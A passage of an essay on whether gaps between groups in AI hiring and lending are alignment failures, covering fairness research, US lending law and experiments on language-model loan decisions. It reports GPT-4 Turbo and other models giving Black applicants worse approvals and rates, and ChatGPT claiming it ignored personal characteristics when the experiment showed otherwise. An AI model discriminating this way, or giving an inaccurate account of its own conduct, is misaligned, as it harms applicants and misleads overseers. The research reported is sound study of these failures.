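When a deployer profits from a gap, teaching its engineers about fairness will achieve little. Kasy points out that engineers and managers have to serve the company's profits whatever their personal qualities, and argues that change has to come from people who can threaten those profits. Unions can strike, consumers can boycott, journalists can create bad publicity, and judges and legislators can change what is legal. Overdorf and colleagues similarly recommend regulation, taxation and democratic governance.

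Law is the most direct of these remedies, but US law is weakest in the cases most important to this view, where an employer accepts a gap in outcomes in order to keep a neutral rule. Such an employer is usually open only to a disparate-impact claim, the kind that federal agencies retreated from in 2026, whereas an employer that seeks to exclude women commits disparate treatment. Private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII, but they first have to find out that the gap exists.

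People without much legal power have sometimes found other ways to exert pressure. Uber drivers, for example, have switched off their apps together so that Uber registers a shortage and raises its prices, then switched them back on to collect the higher fares. Kulynych and colleagues tested whether borrowers could do something similar to a bank, using "protective optimization technologies" (POTs), their term for tools that let people influence a system from outside. With German records of 1,000 loans, they simulated volunteers who take out and repay carefully chosen loans, so that the bank's model learns from those loans the next time it is trained. After ten such loans, the retrained model wrongly rejected nine fewer applicants with little money, but it also approved more people who would not repay. The simulation also gave the volunteers access to the bank's training data, which real borrowers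 wouldn't have.

The last remedy is not to use the system. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes how Oregon withdrew a tool for screening families in child-welfare cases after critics reported racial bias in a similar tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

### Tools that do not work

Wang and colleagues, who include Barocas and Narayanan, object instead that such systems often fail to do what their sellers claim. They use the term "predictive optimization" for machine learning that predicts something about a person's future so that someone can make a decision about that person. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and web pages, they picked eight such tools, used for purposes such as setting bail, hiring and pricing life insurance. They checked each for seven flaws and found some evidence of every flaw in every tool. Much of the evidence, including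 all of it for the life-insurance tool, was partial or circumstantial, often because the companies disclose so little.

Several of the flaws would remain even if the developer had good intentions. A tool may predict accurately but recommend the wrong response, as when a college spends money on counselling a student who is leaving only because she is moving to another city. The records used to build the tool may come from a different population than the people it assesses. And much of what happens to people may be impossible to predict. Epic, a hospital software company, claimed that its model for detecting sepsis scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a standard measure. The measure is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the condition above one who doesn't, so a coin toss scores 0.5. An outside study in 2021 found a score of 0.63. By then, hundreds of hospitals had adopted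 the model.

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that critics of AI overlook this problem. Fairness researchers look for a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, which assumes that the original model was accurate. Audits of hiring tools check whether groups pass at similar rates but rarely test whether the scores predict anything. The paper criticizes an earlier article by Barocas and Selbst, who is also a co-author of the 2022 paper, for assuming that patterns found in data are at least statistically valid. It also argues that alignment research assumes the industry can already make a machine carry out any clearly stated objective and only has to choose the right one.

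The paper sorts 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 into types, from impossible tasks to false advertising. The researchers selected these cases because the technology had failed, so the collection can't show how common failure is. General-purpose models have also become much better at following instructions since 2022, which weakens the criticism of alignment research. But even a very capable model can't predict someone's job performance from an interview video that contains no information about it.

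Narayanan describes a hiring tool of this sort, Retorio, which assesses applicants from video. Journalists found that an applicant's score rose sharply when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background of the same recording, or glasses to the applicant's face. If Retorio's scores don't predict who will do the job well, it fails to do what its makers intended, so it isn't a specification success. It doesn't have the wrong values either. A system with the wrong values reliably pursues something people don't want, and its makers could improve it by giving it a better objective. A better objective wouldn't help Retorio if videos contain no information about who will be good at the job.

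The remedy is to test the product and withdraw it if it fails. Raji and colleagues point out that the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can already act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive. Wang and colleagues would make developers justify a tool before anyone uses it.

Malfunction alone doesn't explain why one group does worse. A score that was pure noise would reject men and women at about the same rate, so a useless tool that rejects more women must have picked up something related to sex. It makes sense to ask where that came from. Many tools also do somewhat better than chance. The interview company HireVue has reported scores between 0.68 and 0.81 on the measure used for the sepsis model. Such a tool will misjudge many individuals but may still pay for itself over thousands of applicants, and in that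 case its objective matters.

Wang and colleagues say that predictive optimization "fails on its own terms", meaning that it doesn't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its sellers publicly claim. Employers may judge it by other standards. Narayanan suspects that many don't care whether their screening software works, because it saves money, gives them a legal defence and spares them from admitting that they don't know how to choose. Wang and colleagues suggest that where nobody can predict success, organizations could draw lots among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A lottery would also save money, but the employer would have to tell applicants that it had chosen among them at random.

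## The view that the answer depends on whose goals count

A hiring tool can satisfy the employer and wrong the applicants, so those who call it a success and those who call it a failure may both be right. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, start by asking whose goals the tool is supposed to serve. Direct alignment means that a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whether or not it harms anyone else. Social alignment means that it pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

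They illustrate the difference with two invented developers. Ted builds a résumé screener and wants it to be free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. The system relies on names, addresses and colleges that correlate with race, and reproduces the bias in the old data. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the system does what Ted was trying to avoid. Mark builds a recommendation system to maximize engagement on a social network. He finds out that it sharply increases political polarization, but leaves it running. This is a failure of social alignment, because the system achieves its goal but harms other people.

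In another version of the story, Mark is dismayed by the polarization. The software and its effects are the same in both versions, but Korinek and Balwit count this one as a failure of direct alignment because Mark gave the system too narrow a goal.

Direct alignment can fail when operators work out what they want, when they convey it to the system, or when the system turns it into actions. Korinek and Balwit place Ted's problem in the last stage and call it an implementation failure. One could also say he conveyed the wrong goal, since training a model on biased hiring decisions amounts to asking it to repeat them.

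They use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and admit that these may be different parties, as they usually are in hiring. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relationship between the AI system, its user, its developer and society. Under this view, a system is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them. When an employer asks a chatbot to score résumés, the employer is the user and the applicant belongs to "society", even though the chatbot's output determines whether she gets an interview.

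### What society agrees on

Social alignment depends on what economists call externalities, which are effects on people who didn't agree to them and get no compensation. Korinek and Balwit count unfair discrimination against job and loan applicants as an externality. They don't want to eliminate every externality. For example, society permits competition, even though a company that improves its AI and takes a rival's customers harms the rival.

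Somebody still has to determine what society wants. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that, under a few reasonable conditions, no method short of dictatorship can always combine individual rankings into a consistent group ranking. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ordering. Suppose nearly everyone prefers A to both B and C, but people disagree about whether B is better than C. A system that chooses B over A is then socially misaligned, but a system that can choose only between B and C isn't misaligned whichever it picks.

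One of their examples of near-universal agreement is that society should refrain from "actively discriminating against minorities". That covers disparate treatment, but people still dispute whether disparate impact is wrong. Until society settles that question, a system that follows an accurate, neutral rule may not count as socially misaligned, even if the rule burdens one group more than others.

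Widening the group whose goals count doesn't help, because larger groups usually agree on less. LaCroix adds that the values everyone shares, such as fairness, are too abstract to serve as an objective. A wider group includes the people a system harms, but it has fewer specific norms by which to judge the system.

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) tries to measure these conflicts. In the simplest case, its score is the chance that two randomly chosen members of a population of people and AI systems hold incompatible goals on an issue. The score measures how divided the population is, not how badly a system treats the people in it. Suppose a lender and its model both pursue profit, and eight applicants share a goal that conflicts with this. Between the lender and the model, the score is 0. Among all ten, 16 of the 45 possible pairs conflict, so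 the score is 0.36. With 98 applicants, only 196 of 4,950 pairs conflict, so the score falls to 0.04, even though the model now works against far more people.

The full version also weights each conflict by how much both parties care about the issue. If the lender doesn't care at all about equal treatment, its conflict with the applicants gets a weight of zero and adds nothing to the score. The score is therefore a poor measure of discrimination, because a deployer can harm people through indifference.

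### Three meanings of "aligned"

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, point out that researchers disagree about what they are aligning, as well as what they are aligning it with. They describe three concepts:

- **Task reliability** compares a system's measurable behaviour with what its developers intended. Any shortfall from fully competent output counts as misalignment.
- **Social judiciousness** judges a system in the setting where people use it, by some outside moral standard. The system is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society.
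- **Takeover avoidance** concerns powerful future systems that might pursue goals contrary to human interests and escape human control.

The turnover model that rejects people who live far from work does well on task reliability, because distance helps it predict who will quit, which is what its developer asked for. It does badly on social judiciousness if the standard rules out carrying the effects of segregated housing into the job market. It raises no concern about takeover, since it only computes a number for each applicant. People who agree on every fact about the model could therefore still disagree about whether it is aligned, because they use different concepts of alignment.

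Jha and colleagues also separate two sources of social harm that need different remedies. One is biased or unrepresentative training data, and the other is powerful people using a system for their own ends. They mention IBM's facial recognition software, which researchers had found to be racially biased and the company had tested with the New York police. More photographs of darker-skinned people in the training data might make such software more accurate, but someone who objects to how the police would use it has no reason to welcome that improvement.

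The word "alignment" can mislead regulators too. Jha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" but doesn't distinguish between these concepts when it discusses audits. A regulator worried about demographic bias could end up with an audit of whether a model can copy itself to other computers.

### When one person's bias is another's alignment

Social judiciousness needs a standard, and people disagree about which one to use. Many studies find that chatbots lean left on political questions, and researchers usually treat this as a defect. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues that we should expect this lean when developers train models to be harmless and honest. Developers discourage hateful and exclusionary text, and they favour answers that match the scientific evidence on subjects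 such as climate change and vaccines. In his view, both aims fit left-leaning politics better than right-leaning.

Meta took the opposite view in 2025, when it announced that leading models had historically leaned left and that its goal was to "remove bias" from its own. Meta and Hagendorff agree on which way the models lean but judge that lean by different goals.

Hagendorff's title is too strong. He admits that many of the studies use unreliable questionnaires. He also notes that developers' principles leave out values that matter more to conservatives, such as loyalty and respect for authority. A company could train a model on those values instead, so the political lean comes from a particular choice of principles, not from alignment in general.

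The dispute extends to discrimination, although a chatbot's political opinions are a different matter from a rejected loan application. Hagendorff considers efforts to stop models from repeating old prejudices a clear example of alignment, but he notes that others call the same efforts "woke" ideology.

### Choosing the target before seeing the result

If people can choose the goal by which they judge a system after they see the outcome, they can reach almost any verdict about whether it failed. Großmann observes that an "intention" may be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome that the person would have endorsed. After a scandal, an employer can pick whichever of these definitions makes the result count as unintended.

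He compares this with negligence law, where a court asks what someone could have known at the time as well as whether the action turned out badly. He also imagines that an AI system in 2000 had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The system would have been aligned by the goals and knowledge of that year. If Transformers later caused severe harm, the same invention would be misaligned in retrospect under a standard based on consequences.

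Under this argument, both sides in a discrimination case need evidence of the screener's intended goal from before the launch, such as a purchase contract, a business case or the instructions to the developer. A critic can't prove that the screener was misaligned just by showing that it rejects more women than men, and the employer can't prove that equality was always part of its goal just by announcing it afterwards.

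That evidence may include little about groups. For *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, annotators read the abstracts of 281 papers on the social side of language-model alignment and labelled each paper's goal, most often as "underspecified". Some of the papers may be clearer in their main text, but an employer buying off-the-shelf software has even less reason than a researcher to spell out its aims. If the employer wrote nothing about groups, it is usually best to assume that its goal gave them no weight. The law in force at the time can still provide a standard that neither side can rewrite later.

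The date matters because deploying a system can change people's values. Großmann expects that people who live with AI systems may come to accept things they once opposed. Applicants who get used to unexplained rejections, for example, might stop expecting reasons. If auditors then judged the system by the new attitudes, they would approve of it partly because it had lowered people's expectations.

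### Four tests for a disputed gap

None of these works offers a procedure for deciding what kind of failure, if any, lies behind a particular gap between groups. The four tests below are a synthesis of their distinctions:

1. **The optimizer test:** would a perfect optimizer of the written objective keep the gap?
2. **The goal test:** does the written objective match the deployer's goal, as stated beforehand?
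3. **The reaction test:** would the deployer, once told about the gap, change the system?
4. **The claim test:** do the law or the people affected have a claim that the deployer ignores?

**The optimizer test** separates gaps that come from the objective from gaps that come from mistakes. For a model that predicts a label, a perfect optimizer would predict it without error for every current applicant. Past records aren't enough, because a model can fit them perfectly by learning patterns that no longer hold. Let r be the share of a group that has the outcome the deployer wants, which is the group's base rate. If the deployer approves exactly those people, the gap that remains is

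r(A) − r(B),

and the model's errors account for the rest of the observed gap.

**The goal test** is needed because the label may be wrong. A system that perfectly optimized Ted's label would copy past discrimination, so the gap would remain even though Ted wanted to avoid racial bias. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would treat unwritten norms as part of any employer's goal. Here the goal includes only what the deployer stated, and norms belong to the claim test. A mismatch then always means the deployer isn't getting what it asked for.

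The reaction test distinguishes the Mark who leaves his recommender running from the Mark who is dismayed by it. But publicity can distort a deployer's reaction. A lender that fixes its model after a lawsuit may only want to avoid another one. A more informative question is what the lender would do if its own analysts reported the problem privately and the fix cost money. Records of how it handled earlier internal warnings can help answer this.

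**The claim test** considers more than the deployer's goals. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel (2025) presents alignment as the fair treatment of people's claims and argues that matching human intentions gives a system too little guidance. The most definite claims are legal ones, but they vary by date and place. The federal rule that abandoned disparate impact in lending took effect on July 21, 2026, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* by NCLC, a consumer group that opposes the change. A lender that used the same model throughout July, with the same gap between groups, could have faced a disparate-impact claim under the federal regulation only for decisions made before that date.

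New Jersey, by contrast, adopted a rule in December 2025 confirming that the state's anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact (Jaworski and Bernstein, 2026, *N.J. Attorney General Preserves Disparate Impact Theory of Lending Discrimination for Borrowers*). Both rules are now being challenged in court. Mortgage lenders sued over New Jersey's rule in September 2026, arguing that it pushes them towards race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). In October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the federal rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

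Because the law is unsettled, the claim test also covers what applicants could reasonably demand regardless of local law. For instance, someone who would repay a loan has a stronger complaint about being refused than someone who would not.

### One lender, four possible causes

Suppose a lender's model receives 1,000 applications from each of two racial groups and approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B. At least four causes could produce these rates. In each case, assume the model makes no mistakes other than those described.

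The lender's stated goal is to lend to people who will repay, and its model predicts repayment. In each group, 600 people would repay. But 250 people in group B have no credit file, perhaps because they have always paid rent and bills in cash, and the model rejects them all, including 150 who would have repaid.

**A useless proxy.** The goal, the label and the repayment rates stay the same, and everyone has a credit file. The model rejects 250 people in group B because they use prepaid phones. Phone type predicted default in the old records only because of a billing fault that the phone company has since fixed. Again, 150 of those rejected would have repaid.

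**Deliberate profit-seeking.** Again, 600 people in each group would repay, but 150 of those in group B want loans too small to cover the lender's paperwork costs. The lender's stated goal is profit, and its model predicts the profit on each loan. Its analysts reported the gap in approvals between the groups before the launch, and the lender launched the model anyway.

The lender wants to lend to people who will repay, and the model correctly predicts who will. In group B, 450 people would repay, compared with 600 in group A, because fewer people in group B earn enough.

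| Cause | Would a perfect optimizer keep the gap? | Does the objective match the stated goal? | Would the lender change it? | Is there an ignored claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing records | No | Yes | Probably, if better records are cheap | Yes, if the lender could easily get the records |
| Useless proxy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, since the rule serves no purpose |
| Profit-seeking | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, from the 150 who would repay, though its legal force is disputed |
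| Income gap | Yes | Yes | No | Weak against this lender |

With missing records or a useless proxy, the lender turns away 150 good customers, so the model fails by the lender's own standard. The lender may not notice, because it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Deleting phone type costs almost nothing, but checking rent and utility payments costs money. If the lender learns about the missing records and decides that 150 more loans aren't worth that expense, it has accepted the gap, and the case becomes a specification success.

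The profit-seeking and income-gap cases differ only on the claim test. Both are specification successes, and neither a better model nor the lender's own documents would distinguish them on the other tests. But the profit-seeking lender refuses 150 people who would repay, while the other lender refuses 150 people whom a loan might leave in debt they can't pay off. The second group may have a strong claim against whoever caused the income gap, or a claim to public help, but the lender can't satisfy either claim by lending them money they can't repay.

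The stated goal can also change the result. If the profit-seeking lender had promised in its business plan to lend to everyone able to repay, its objective would fail the goal test. If it had made that promise only in its advertising, while stating a profit goal in its internal plan, the plan would be better evidence of its goal, but the advertising would strengthen the applicants' claim.

In practice, gaps often have several causes. If 600 people in group A and 510 in group B would repay, 9 of the 15 percentage points would remain even if the model predicted repayment perfectly, and the other 6 would come from error. A lender who said that the model reflects a real difference and a critic who said that it rejects people who would repay would then both be right.

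### Does this let everyone off?

If every system is aligned with somebody, a lender can call its model aligned while its critics call it misaligned, and it may seem that nobody is accountable for the result. A software company can say that it served the lender's goals, and the lender can say that it trusted the software company.

But saying whom a system serves doesn't excuse anyone. A getaway driver who follows the robbers' plan is aligned with the robbers, and this helps show who was responsible for the robbery. Likewise, when a discriminatory model does what a lender knowingly asked of it, the lender can't blame a malfunction. If the model fails the lender too, the developer may have to explain why it didn't test the model. And if nearly everyone agrees that lenders shouldn't penalize applicants for their race, a model that does so is socially misaligned, however well it serves the lender.

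*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) also raises the question of what gives anyone the right to set a system's objective. A system may improve people's lives and still lack authority over them if they have no reason to accept its rule as justified. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a problem of governance, in which institutions have to decide whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and let affected communities contest those decisions. In reply to a paper that Gabriel co-wrote, however, Großmann argues that aligning AI with principles from a fair process only moves the difficulty from finding the right values to defining a fair process.

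The objection still has some force where society is divided. If people can't agree on whether a lender must offer unprofitable small loans, Korinek and Balwit's definition can't be used to judge a lender that refuses them. The lender's choice stands while the disagreement lasts, and the people it turns down are worse off.

Korinek and Balwit want governance to settle such conflicts. They also suggest AI impact assessments, because operators may have little incentive to look for the harm they cause. The model is the environmental assessment that governments often require before someone builds a highway or an airport. A lender that had to publish its objective and the gap it expected before launch could not later claim that it had a different goal or did not know about the gap.

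## Lending: does the gap serve the lender's goal?

A lender makes money by lending to people who will repay and charging them more than the loan costs. That goal is easier to define than an employer's goal of hiring good staff, so lending makes it easier to test whether a gap between groups helps or hurts the deployer.

Lenders often say that unequal lending hurts them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) summarizes a comment from an industry group that says its members have "every incentive" to lend to all creditworthy borrowers and to find policies that needlessly prevent such loans. Opponents of the rule make a similar point. Rouzer's press release about the October lawsuit cites an estimate that financial institutions would take in $2 billion more a year if they gave Black customers the same access to their products. Revenue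 isn't profit, but if both sides are right, unequal lending is largely a mistake that lenders would like to correct. Studies of American mortgages support this for some gaps and contradict it for others.

### Charging more for the same risk

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, buy mortgages from lenders and cover the losses if borrowers default. In return they charge a fee that depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers with the same fee pay different interest rates, the difference isn't a charge for credit risk, because the lender no longer bears that risk.

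Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) used this arrangement in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* to compare borrowers of equal risk. Black and Latino borrowers paid higher rates than others, which cost them more than $450 million a year in total. On the loans that Fannie and Freddie bought, the gap was about as large at financial technology companies as at other lenders. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, cite other estimates, in which the average difference is 7 to 8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and the total cost is roughly $765 million a year.

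One possible explanation is that lenders charge what each borrower will accept. Suppose a lender offers 6.0% to people who will probably compare several offers and 6.3% to everyone else. If 70% of group A compare offers but only 40% of group B do, group A pays 6.09% on average and group B pays 6.18%. The lender can produce this gap of 9 basis points without data on race, using only a model that predicts who will compare offers.

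A better model would keep the gap and might widen it, because it would identify borrowers whom the crude model mistook for careful shoppers, and the lender could charge them more. The incentive to serve every creditworthy customer doesn't close the gap either, because these customers already get loans. They pay too much and rarely find out what anyone else paid. If a lender knows this and keeps using the model, the model is doing what the lender wants.

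### Better prediction with uneven gains

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) asked in *Predictably Unequal?* who gains when lenders replace an older statistical model with machine learning. They trained both kinds of model to predict default on US mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the switch. In a simulated credit market, machine learning increased differences in interest rates both between groups and within them.

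Suppose the old model gives a large set of borrowers the same 10% risk of default. The new model finds a pattern that separates them into people with a 5% risk and people with a 15% risk. If 60% of group A but only 40% of group B fall into the safer set, the average estimate drops to 9% for group A and rises to 11% for group B. If the groups are the same size, the overall average is still 10%, but most of group B now faces a higher price.

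A flexible model might find real relationships between finances and default that the old model was too simple to represent. It might also infer race from the other inputs and use race in place of information it lacks. Fuster and colleagues attribute the wider differences in rates mainly to the greater flexibility rather than to inferring race.

The distinction affects what borrowers can complain about. Someone whose actual risk of default is 15% has lost a subsidy from safer people who had the same score under the old model, which is unpleasant but hard to call discrimination. If the model has inferred race, a safe borrower may be charged more because of the repayment records of others of the same race. In both cases the lender gets the more accurate predictions it asked for. Even a perfect predictor would leave whatever gap comes from actual differences in default.

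### When credit files contain less information

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found a gap that does make lenders lose good customers. They linked anonymized credit records on 50 million Americans to property deeds, lender data and a marketing database with information about each person's background. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default. On the measure used for the sepsis model, it did 7% to 9% worse for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others.

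Noise in a credit score can lead to rejections even if the score isn't too low on average. A hypothetical lender approves anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. Half of its applicants are safe and repay 95% of the time, and the rest repay 75% of the time. When an applicant has a full credit file, the lender's model identifies the type correctly nine times out of ten. The people it labels safe repay 93% of the time, so the lender approves them. When the file is thin, the model is right only seven times out of ten. The people it labels safe then repay 89% of the time, so the lender rejects them all, even though the safe applicants among them are as reliable as those with full files.

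Blattner and Nelson tried to fix the predictions by training a separate model for each group, giving some groups more weight in training, and using machine learning on hundreds of features from the credit reports. None of this reduced the difference in accuracy between groups by much. About half of the difference came from what the files contained, such as a short history, few loans, past defaults or only one type of credit. They think some of the rest reflects differences in how lenders report defaults and in how predictable default is.

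The problem also perpetuates itself. A person who can't get a loan can't build a record of repaying one, so a rejection today leaves the next lender with less information. The first lender to approve that person bears the risk, but its competitors can see the improved record by buying a credit report.

### Nobody repays a loan they didn't get

A lender sees whether the people it approved repay, but not whether the people it rejected would have. If its model wrongly rejects thousands of safe applicants, the repayments they would have made don't appear in its accounts. Its next model learns from the approved loans, so more data of the same kind may not reveal the mistake.

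Blattner and Nelson dealt with this by looking at whether rejected mortgage applicants defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. Among people who did get mortgages, default on these other debts correlated strongly with default on the mortgage, so it was a reasonable substitute.

They also used Community Reinvestment Act exams, in which regulators check whether banks serve the whole of their local communities. Banks lend more just before an exam, approving some people they would usually turn down. The repayment records of these extra borrowers show how risky the applicants near the cut-off are.

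From this evidence, Blattner and Nelson built a model of a mortgage lender. They estimated that the standard deviation of the noise in credit scores is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. When they simulated equally precise scores for everyone and kept people's actual risk of default the same, the gap in approvals shrank by up to half. Nearly half of the increase in approvals for minority applicants came from correcting rejections of people to whom it made economic sense to lend.

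A perfect predictor would therefore remove much of this gap, so that part of the gap is an error by the lender's own standard. But a better algorithm trained on the existing files would leave most of the gap in place. If a gap remains after the algorithm improves, the objective may be harmful or the records may be poor. The lender needs better records to find out which, and if it decides they cost too much, it has accepted the gap.

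### How much of the gap is risk?

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) found that lenders' treatment of applicants explains little of the racial gap in mortgage denials (*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper). They used confidential data on mortgage applications, including recommendations from government underwriting software that doesn't use race. Minority applicants tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to what they owned, and the software was less likely to approve them. Such risk factors explained most of the gap in lenders' denials. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and the researchers attribute at least some of it to risk factors they couldn't observe directly.

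This is good evidence that few loan officers now reject people for being Black, but it doesn't show that the risk factors are equally accurate for everyone. Blattner and Nelson point out that research on discrimination usually compares applicants with the same credit score, whereas they study the score itself. If a safe applicant gets a low score because she has little credit history, and the lender rejects her for it, the score fully explains her denial in the data, even though she would have repaid.

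The two papers are compatible because a large part of the gap can result from scores that lenders apply consistently, and some of that part can still come from errors in the scores. In Blattner and Nelson's simulation, equalizing the precision of scores closed at most half of the approval gap, so real differences in risk, including those due to income and wealth, could explain much of the rest.

### A language model that sees the applicant's race

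Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, tested lending decisions by GPT-4 Turbo, which nobody had trained to predict repayment. They made six versions of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022, varying only the applicant's race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They asked the model whether to approve each loan and what interest rate to offer.

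GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than white applicants who were otherwise identical. To put that in context, Bowen and colleagues worked out how far a white applicant's credit score would have to fall to have the same effect. An increase of 61 points, one standard deviation in their data, raised approvals by 4.3 percentage points. The effect of race was therefore equivalent to

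(8.5 / 4.3) × 61 ≈ 120 points.

Black applicants also faced interest rates about 35 basis points higher. The differences were larger for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, a Black borrower with an average-sized loan would pay roughly $35,000 more in interest over 30 years.

The researchers repeated the test on seven other models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Averaged across the models, Black applicants needed a credit score about 52 points higher for the same chance of approval. One small Meta model approved everybody, and two other models showed no significant gap in approvals, but all eight offered Black applicants higher interest rates.

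Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer to 74% of the requests about Black applicants and nearly all of those about white applicants. When the researchers let it write at length, it often wrote that race shouldn't be a factor in lending. Its training against discrimination had produced another difference in treatment. All of these models date from April 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about the models banks can buy now.

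Few lenders would put race in a prompt, so Bowen and colleagues also tried indirect signals. GPT-4 Turbo's approval rate was 1.3 percentage points lower for applicants with names that most people perceive as Black than for those with names perceived as white, and its interest rates were 10 basis points higher. When the researchers used cities instead of names, applicants from the city with the largest Black share of residents in each state got rates 6 basis points higher, with no significant difference in approvals. Names and cities can also indicate a person's finances, but these applicants had the same income, debts and credit scores.

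### Did the model's gap make financial sense?

If Black borrowers default more often than white borrowers with the same application, a model that rates them lower might be predicting risk. To check this, Bowen and colleagues matched 1,000 approved loans from 2022 to Freddie Mac's records and followed them until the autumn of 2024. They found no significant difference in late payment between Black and white borrowers, and concluded that the language model's disparities were unlikely to maximize profit.

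The conclusion is plausible, but the loan records support it only weakly. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) report the difference as 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.2, in slides for a later talk on the same experiment, also titled *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. The true difference could plausibly be anything from about 7 points lower for Black borrowers to 9 points higher, a wide range given that fewer than 10% of all borrowers fell behind. The sample also includes only approved loans, so it can't show how rejected applicants would have done.

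A test that hid each borrower's race from GPT-4 Turbo provides better evidence. The model suggested rates averaging 30 basis points higher for Black borrowers, but the difference fell to a statistically insignificant 5.5 basis points once the researchers accounted for credit score, debts and loan size. When they told the model each borrower's real race, the difference after the same adjustment was 43 basis points. The model had the same financial information both times, so the increase came from adding race, and the repayment records don't show that this made its prices more accurate.

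Even when repayment is equal, a lender can profit by overcharging a safe borrower who accepts the offer. The price gaps on guaranteed mortgages can arise this way. Bowen and colleagues found no significant gap in real lenders' rates after adjusting for risk, but with only 1,000 loans they couldn't have reliably detected a gap of 7 or 8 basis points. The case against the approval gap is stronger, because a lender earns nothing by turning away someone who would have repaid.

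The researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo only whether the loan should be approved and at what rate, not to maximize profit. When they asked ChatGPT in March 2024 whether it would discriminate in evaluating loans, it replied that it relied on objective criteria and ignored personal characteristics. By that standard too, the experiment revealed an alignment failure.

### Telling the model to "use no bias"

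Bowen and colleagues then added the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" to each of the two questions. The approval gap disappeared, and the interest-rate gap fell from 35 basis points to 14. The instruction also lowered white applicants' rates by about 11 basis points, so Black applicants didn't gain at white applicants' expense.

Another version of the prompt, which told the model to comply with fair lending law, reduced the approval gap by about 70% and the interest-rate gap by about 30%, less than the plainer wording did. The training data of leading models include the text of the lending laws, so GPT-4 Turbo presumably already had the relevant information. As with the hidden rule in the simulated café, the model followed the norm much more reliably when the prompt stated it.

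It is less clear whether the instruction repairs the model. The researchers tested it only on GPT-4 Turbo and only with explicit labels for race. Cook and Kazinnik, who ran similar experiments on models that anyone can download, worry that such prompts "may mask bias without actually remediating it". The bias appeared to be deeply embedded in the models they tested, so they prefer to change the models' internal calculations.

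Race can affect a model's lending decisions in unpredictable ways. Researchers told Mistral, a small French model, that a Black or white man with a given credit score was seeking a bank loan. At low scores, the model quoted Black men higher interest rates than white men but was more confident about approving their loans. A lender that checked only approvals would have found a gap in favour of Black applicants and missed the higher rates.

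An equal decision is an improvement for the applicant even if race still affects the calculations inside the model. But the lender can't assume decisions will stay equal when it rewrites the prompt, changes the model or sends names instead of labels. It would have to repeat the test after each change, which would cost little compared with a bad loan.

### Applying the four tests

The table assumes a lender that wants profit within the law and knows about the gap.

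| Source of the gap | Would a perfect optimizer keep it? | Does the objective match the lender's goal? | Would the lender change it? | Is there an ignored claim? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging what borrowers will accept | Yes | Yes, if the pricing is legal | Only under pressure | Yes, from borrowers who pay more for equal risk | Specification success, but socially misaligned if equal risk should mean equal prices |
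| More accurate prediction | Yes, where risk really differs | Yes | No | Weak, unless the model infers race | Specification success |
| Thin credit files | No | Yes | If better records are cheap enough | Yes, from people who would repay | Failure by the lender's own goal, unless it accepts the gap |
| A language model reacting to race | No | No, the prompt omits the goal | Probably, since the first fix is a sentence | Yes, from applicants treated differently because of race | Alignment failure |

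A single mortgage model can have several of these problems at once. It might predict default more accurately than its predecessor, but still be unreliable for people with little credit history and pass its scores to pricing software that charges whatever each borrower will pay. Better credit records would then help more minority applicants get loans without stopping the lender from overcharging them.

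### What changed on July 21, 2026

When a lender's goal is profit within the law, a new rule can change the goal while the model stays the same. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate based on race, sex and several other characteristics. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, said that Congress had intended an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs*. An official comment added that people could use the test to challenge neutral factors in credit-scoring systems.

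The new rule removes the effects test and the reference to it in the comment on credit scoring. Under the rule, the Act bars neutral criteria only if they stand in for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of that characteristic. This covers traditional redlining but may not cover a proxy that a training algorithm found by itself, since no one at the lender intended to use it.

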